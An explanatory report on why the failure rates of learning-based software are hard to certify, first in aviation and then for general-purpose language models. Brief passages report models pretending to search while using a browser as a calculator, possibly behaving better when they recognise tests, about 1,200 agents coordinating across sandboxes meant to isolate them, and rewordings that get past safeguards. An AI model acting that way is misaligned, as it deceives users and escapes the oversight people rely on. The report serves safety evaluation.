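There is no accepted way to show that software that learns from data meets aviation's strictest limits. The draft industry standard covers only functions whose failure would be "major" or less severe. The limit for major failures is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, which is 10,000 times looser than the limit for catastrophic failures. Several methods might support stronger claims, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

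The software is usually a neural network, a program that turns inputs such as camera images into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic. A training program, not a programmer, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, which are called weights. In supervised learning, programmers supply examples with the right answers, and the training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those answers.

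### Why the existing standards do not fit

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, expects developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that training a neural network breaks this link. A requirement to detect a runway from three miles away does not correspond to any particular weight, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from the weights what the network will do when the runway is wet.

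Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise also stops being useful for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a network 100 percent coverage, because every input activates all of its units to some degree. Failure modes and effects analysis becomes harder too. The FAA warns that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour, and they cannot trace the effects of a failure they have not identified.

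The proposed replacement, learning assurance, applies the checks to the data and the training. Developers must show that their examples suit the intended use, test the network on separate data, and keep records of how they produced each version. They then check the network again on the aircraft's computer, which may do arithmetic slightly differently from the machine that trained it.

### What the rules cover in late 2026

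Most of the rules are still drafts. EASA (2026) sorts AI by the role left to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from development assurance levels, so a Level 1 system could still need assurance level A if its bad advice could destroy the aircraft.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which cover Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* described them as the first of two steps. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft concept paper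 that extends its technical guidance to Level 3.

The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from committees of the engineering body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committees' first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and worked examples to follow in June 2027.

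| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules | Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending |
| EASA's draft concept paper | Adds Level 3 and further techniques, such as learning by trial and error | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Priority for networks that stay fixed in service, starting with low-risk uses | A plan from July 2024, with no date for general guidance |
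| ARP6983/ED-324 | Supervised learning, fixed in service, up to assurance level C | Draft |

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first reject machine learning at assurance levels A and B. The FAA has no such published cut-off but wants companies to begin with less critical functions. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion.

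In 2024, the FAA thought that American and foreign regulators might share methods for high-criticality networks in three to five years. It also noted that level D may be enough for a system that could make a small drone lose control, because fewer people are at risk. Drones could therefore give engineers experience with networks that control aircraft long before airliners do.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

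DO-178C assigns software no failure rate. But a neural network can run as its developers built it and still misread some images, so someone must decide how many errors are acceptable. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as "either correct and qualified" or neither, yet they also equate its safety with its performance at set thresholds. Developers usually measure that performance per image, while aviation sets its limits per flight hour.

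A vision system that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, it makes 3.6 errors an hour on average. That average is the same whether the errors are spread out or clustered, so it does not give the number of separate failures.

If errors are independent, the system fails about 3.6 times an hour, nearly always for a tenth of a second. Engineers could make it ignore any reading that lasts fewer than four images. Four independent errors in a row would occur 0.0036 times per billion hours, well within the limit for a catastrophic failure.

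But successive images are nearly identical. If low sun on a wet runway makes the network misread one image, it will probably misread the next, so errors occur in long runs.

| Length of each failure | Wrong images in a row | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 30 | 8 hours |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 83 hours |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 10,000 hours |

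Every row has the same error rate per image. The four-image rule removes all the failures in the first row and none in the others. A 30-second failure during a landing could be fatal, while one lasting a tenth of a second might go unnoticed.

Even a small share of clustered errors invalidates the calculation. If 1 wrong image in 1,000 belongs to a 30-second run of errors, such runs occur about 12,000 times per billion hours, slightly above the limit for a major failure. Engineers therefore have to count whole failures in continuous recordings and apply the rule of three to hours or landings instead of images.

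### Statistical bounds on new inputs

EASA's guidance asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how badly a network could perform on inputs it has not met before. The simplest version extends the rule of three. A network with error rate ε gets n independent examples right with a probability of at most exp(−εn). If training could have produced any of M networks, the chance that some network with an error rate above ε gets every example right is at most M × exp(−εn). Setting this to 5 percent gives:

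ε = (ln M + 3)/n

When a finished network is tested on fresh examples, M is 1 and the formula becomes the rule of three. If it is tested on its training examples instead, M is enormous, because the training program searched for weights that fit those examples and some bad networks could fit them by luck.

| Evidence, with no errors | Bound for 13,000 weights | Bound for 10 million weights |
|---|---|---|
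| 1 million training examples | 29% | None below 100% |
| 1 million fresh test examples | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |

The table assumes that each weight takes up 32 bits. The training bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including ones that training would never produce. Statisticians have found tighter bounds. In 2017, for example, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a bound of about 16 percent on the error rate of a network that misclassified about 3 percent of test images. That was an advance, but a bound of 16 percent can't show that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

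Fresh tests are much stronger evidence, provided that the examples are independent and resemble those the aircraft will meet. A million images from 100 landings count as closer to 100 independent examples than to a million, and 100 landings without a failure show only that the network fails on fewer than 3 percent of landings. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 landings would take 300,000 varied landings without a failure, which is less than 1 percent of the world's airline flights in 2025. Developers could plausibly record that many, so fresh tests might support claims up to level C, but a claim of one in a billion would take 3 billion landings.

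### A defined operating domain

Developers can make their test data more representative by restricting the conditions in which the network may operate. The operational design domain lists these conditions, such as the ranges of visibility, sun angle and runway slope that the network must handle. The system also needs a detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and hands control to the pilot or another system.

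Covering even a modest domain is difficult. Ten conditions with five bands each have about 9.8 million combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in every combination would take 300 images of each, or about 2.9 billion images. Developers test far fewer and assume that the network behaves similarly between the conditions they tested. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the aircraft's operation into a domain for the network.

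The detector is no easier to assess. Suppose an aircraft leaves the domain once in 1,000 hours, the network always fails when it does, and the detector misses 1 case in 100. An undetected failure then happens once in 100,000 hours, which just meets the limit for a major failure. Reaching one in a billion hours would require a detector that misses only 1 case in a million, and engineers would need 3 million unfamiliar situations to test it. They can test only with the kinds of unfamiliar situations that somebody has imagined or recorded. The detector also offers no protection when the network misreads an image that looks ordinary.

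### Proof for small networks

Mathematical proof avoids sampling. The standard test case for this approach is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version looked up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to imitate the tables.

Guy Katz, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues tried to prove properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Each network has 300 units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. That makes 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one at a time. Their program considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when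 the proof requires it. It proved many properties, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on some.

These proofs concern single outputs, and a sequence of individually sensible outputs can still end in a collision. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters, assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly and the intruder flew straight. Even then, they found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision.

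The proof must also describe the arithmetic that the aircraft's computer performs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can cause wrong outputs from image networks that a verification program had classified as safe.

Where those conditions hold, proof could support a level A claim about one property of a small network. Proof works for ACAS Xu because the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a runway, so engineers can prove only narrower properties of a network that processes camera images, such as that slightly brightening one particular image never changes the network's answer.

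### A simple monitor that takes over

Engineers can also leave the network unproven and build a conventional program around it. A monitor checks each output against a safe range and switches to a simpler backup if the output falls outside it. In a landing system, the backup might be to climb away and try again.

The calculation resembles the one for a latent failure. If the network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm in 1 case in 10,000, harm occurs once in 10 million hours. That meets the limit for a hazardous failure, although neither part would come close alone. The 1-in-10,000 figure must hold in situations where the network fails, because glare that causes the network to fail may also cause a monitor that uses the same camera to fail.

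The general standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754, lets designers combine a level A part with an independent part as low as level C in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. In principle, such a function could therefore use a level C network if an independent level A monitor checked it. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's initial position is that a network's level can't be reduced merely because it is one part of a larger system.

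The FAA wants research on whether engineers have designed the monitor correctly and how confident they can be in the backup. It also asks why designers would not use the backup all the time if it guarantees safety. Usually the reason is that the backup is less useful. For example, a backup that always climbs away would prevent the aircraft from landing. For ACAS Xu, the backup's drawback can instead be the memory it needs. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed keeping parts of the original tables for situations where they could not verify the networks, which still saved much of the memory that the full tables require.

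A vision system has no such table as a backup. A monitor could compare the system's estimate of the runway's position with one from satellite navigation. But if the satellite position is accurate to 10 metres and a safe landing needs accuracy to 3 metres, the monitor cannot detect an error of 5 metres, so the safety of that landing depends on the network.

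## What do these limits mean for general-purpose AI in high-stakes use?

Developers can measure how often a general-purpose AI model makes common mistakes, but their tests cannot show that it will almost never do something disastrous, partly because people use it so many times. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous output. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of dangerous outputs is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate at that bound would mean about 300,000 dangerous outputs a day.

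Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code or, as "agents", operate other software. People query them billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion uses a day, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen about once a day. By comparison, a failure that occurs once in a billion flight hours would happen about once every 13 years across the world's larger jets, at the 2025 rate of flying.

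A catastrophic aircraft failure kills people by definition, but most bad AI outputs harm nobody. A dangerous answer is usually a precursor, which leads to disaster only if someone is able and willing to act on it. An agent that can move money or change medical records can cause harm without such a person, so the same error rate matters more for that agent.

### Estimating outputs that no test has shown

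Early work on this problem used tiny models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random text would make a model output one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

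Some methods used importance sampling, as driverless-car simulations do, to favour inputs that made the token likely. Another method recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method is valid only if the two parts are independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

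Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that both methods have trouble with the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so its estimate is zero. The other method wrongly assumes that the parts it recombines are independent. This mostly makes its estimate too high, whereas the same assumption about aircraft backups makes the estimate too low.

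Parulekar and Liu's alternative works in stages. To estimate a one-in-a-billion chance, a program could select the most extreme tenth of cases, generate more cases like them, and repeat until it had made nine selections. It could then multiply the nine conditional probabilities without assuming independence. The method had less bias than recombination, but recombination could still be the better choice where an underestimate would be much worse than an overestimate.

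In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. They measured wasteful answers, such as extremely long ones, to prompts built from random numbers. They warn that the results do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

Estimates of this kind can still reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and Tiwari concentrated their tests on inputs likely to cause failures and found that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates.

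### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the chance of a dangerous answer for each test query. They then used the ten highest values to forecast the highest chance among many more queries. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that:

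−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from the test results. In an invented example, tests of 100 and 1,000 queries give the first two rows below. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 as the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
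| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was about a factor of 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

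The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue, but they did not study cases where users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test. The formula also assumes one of the three possible shapes in extreme value theory, and forecasts can be very sensitive to that shape, as in the road-junction example.

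Measuring the chance of a harmful answer can take thousands of answers per query. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling, using a version of the model altered to make harmful answers more likely. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their method requires access to the model's weights, which companies usually keep secret.

These methods also need a reliable way to recognize dangerous outputs, and developers often use another language model as the grader. Suppose one output in a million is dangerous, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. A million outputs would then include about 100 false alarms and one dangerous output. People can check 100 alarms, but that won't reveal a dangerous output the grader missed.

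### Do the tests resemble real use?

An airliner has a fairly narrow range of uses, but a general-purpose model may translate a recipe for one person and advise another on a drug dose. Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim must specify the users and conditions it covers. His example is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. Someone who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get a wrong answer about 13 percent of the time, while someone who asks them in the reverse proportion would get one about 41 percent of the time.

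OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, then compared the predictions with its behavior after release.

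Most predictions for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was 21 times too low. The model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 35 of every 100,000 replies, compared with a predicted 1.7. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the method did not clearly beat assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better where rates changed substantially.

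Another advantage of the replayed conversations was that GPT-5.2 rarely recognized them as tests. When the researchers asked it to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests and a similar share of replayed ones, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional tests.

A model might behave better when it recognizes a test, a possibility that engineers don't have to consider when they test an aircraft valve. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But in the extreme case where a model recognizes 99 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of 10,000 clean results would be informative. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, and even that assumes the unrecognized tests are typical of real use.

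Replaying conversations is unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. It has about a 10 percent chance of appearing. But at a billion conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

### Frequent updates and determined users

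Airliner designs change slowly, but the OpenAI study covers four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI also changed the standing instructions it gives the model. An evaluator may therefore not know which version a safety record applies to.

Heavy use could make up for this. At a billion uses a day, a version accumulates 60 billion uses in 60 days. If nothing dangerous happened and developers could be sure of that, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 20 billion uses. Evidence about airliners and driverless cars accumulates more slowly. But if developers learn of only 1 dangerous output in 1,000, having no reports of any supports a bound of only one in 20 million uses, or 50 dangerous outputs a day. Some harm also happens long after the conversation, where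 the developer will not see it.

AI developers also face users who search for failures. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for help with spreading xenophobia, but a 19 percent chance with the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low failure rate in random use is therefore little protection against someone who keeps rewording a request.

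### Many copies of one model

Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so having copies check each other may achieve very little. Suppose three copies check each output for danger, and each misses 1 dangerous output in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only 1 dangerous output in a million would get past all three. But if 1 percent of dangerous outputs are of a kind that each copy misses 90 percent of the time, about 1 dangerous output in 140 would get past all three, which is only slightly better than the 1 in 100 that a single copy misses.

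Models from different developers may share fewer weaknesses, but they learn from much of the same text, and some questions are hard for all of them, as with separately written programs. People can share these weaknesses too. Zhao cites an experiment in which people overlooked some of a model's errors, particularly on difficult questions. If a hospital's model gives bad advice once in 1,000 cases and a pharmacist independently misses 1 error in 100, harm occurs in 1 case in 100,000. If the pharmacist misses 1 in 5 of the model's errors because they look plausible, harm occurs in 1 case in 5,000.

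Isolation between agents can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated for days even though they were in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and people had assumed they were isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of findings by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

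Shared weaknesses also change how harm is distributed over time. Suppose 10,000 companies use AI for a critical task, and each company's system fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about 10 systems fail each day, and days with more than 30 failures almost never occur. If all the companies use one model with one hidden fault, there might be no failures for 999 days and 10,000 on the next. The average is the same, but society may be able to cope with only the first pattern. Regulators who look only at the failure rate of each system would miss this tail risk.

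### Who wants a number, and what would support it?

Some researchers want AI developers to limit risk directly, as aviation does. In "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies set a maximum acceptable probability for harm of a given severity. They considered current risk estimates too unreliable to be the main basis for deciding whether to release a model. For now, they would use the thresholds mainly to help decide which of a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards.

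Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues went further in "Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI" (2025), which applies methods from industries such as nuclear power to the paths by which an AI system could cause harm. A calculation of this kind, with invented numbers, might run as follows:

1. Ten people a day ask a model for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, or 3,650 people a year.
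2. The safeguards fail for 1 request in 1,000, so 3.65 people a year get an answer.
3. One answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

The result is one disaster in about 2,700 years. But if each person tries 1,000 times and the attempts are independent, 63 percent of people will get an answer, and the estimate becomes one disaster in about four years. Developers can measure how often safeguards fail and how often persistent users get past them, but nobody can measure the third number. If the estimate of that number is off by a factor of 100, the result will be too.

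Most developers avoid this calculation by setting capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known type of weapon. METR counts twelve company policies of this general kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also sets no numerical limit on probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

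Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues listed several arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a disaster even when experts push it to try. That argument does not require estimating a tiny probability, but it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause a disaster. The developer must then argue that safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well, which brings back the problem of estimating how likely rare failures are.

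Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (2024) that policy should not rely on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate and no established theory from which to derive one. Forecasters can only offer personal judgments, and a good record on common events does not show that they can judge rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

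| Position | Evidence it accepts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set a limit on the probability of harm | Measured failure rates, plus expert estimates where measurement is impossible | The result can depend mostly on the expert estimates |
| Set limits on capabilities | Tests of what a model can do when experts push it | The tests don't measure how often safeguards fail |
| Require a safety case | Tests, safeguards and operating records, tied together by an argument that others can challenge | Small doubts about many claims add up |
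| Reject probabilities of AI catastrophe | Past rates for comparable events, or an established theory | Regulators still have to decide how much protection is enough |

The critics are right to doubt the final figure in the weapon example, because its third step is a guess. Their objection is much weaker for failures that developers can count. OpenAI published predictions that turned out to be wrong by up to a factor of 21, so people now know roughly how far to trust the method. The weapon calculation is still useful for working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. To keep the risk below one disaster in 10,000 years, no more than about one answer in 37,000 could lead to an attack. If nobody can defend that figure, the developer needs stronger safeguards.

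A modest claim about one use is easier to support. In Zhao's example, a company would accept a customer-service model only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures in billing disputes was below 2.5 percent. About 120 representative, independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The result would apply only to that version of the model, those customers and that task.

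### Which aviation practices can AI developers use?

Incident reporting transfers most easily to AI, because it does not depend on knowing the failure rate in advance. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. METR wants investigators to find out what drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced it, which may be harder than examining a broken aircraft part.

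AI developers can also release a model in stages, much as a fleet can grow only as fast as its safety record justifies. A developer could start with 10 million uses, then make each new stage as large as all the earlier ones combined. After seven more stages without a failure, the model would have had 1.28 billion uses. By the rule of three, each of those seven stages could have been expected to produce at most about three failures. The developer would have to notice failures quickly and pause when one occurred.

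This works best for accidental failures, since attackers may wait until the model is widely available. It also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone faster than any regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. But if the company publishes the weights, other people can keep using their copies.

Developers can also adopt aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A hospital could let a model suggest a dose but have a separate, conventional program reject any dose above a fixed maximum. The program would catch an extreme overdose, whatever led the model to suggest it, but would miss a wrong dose within the permitted range.
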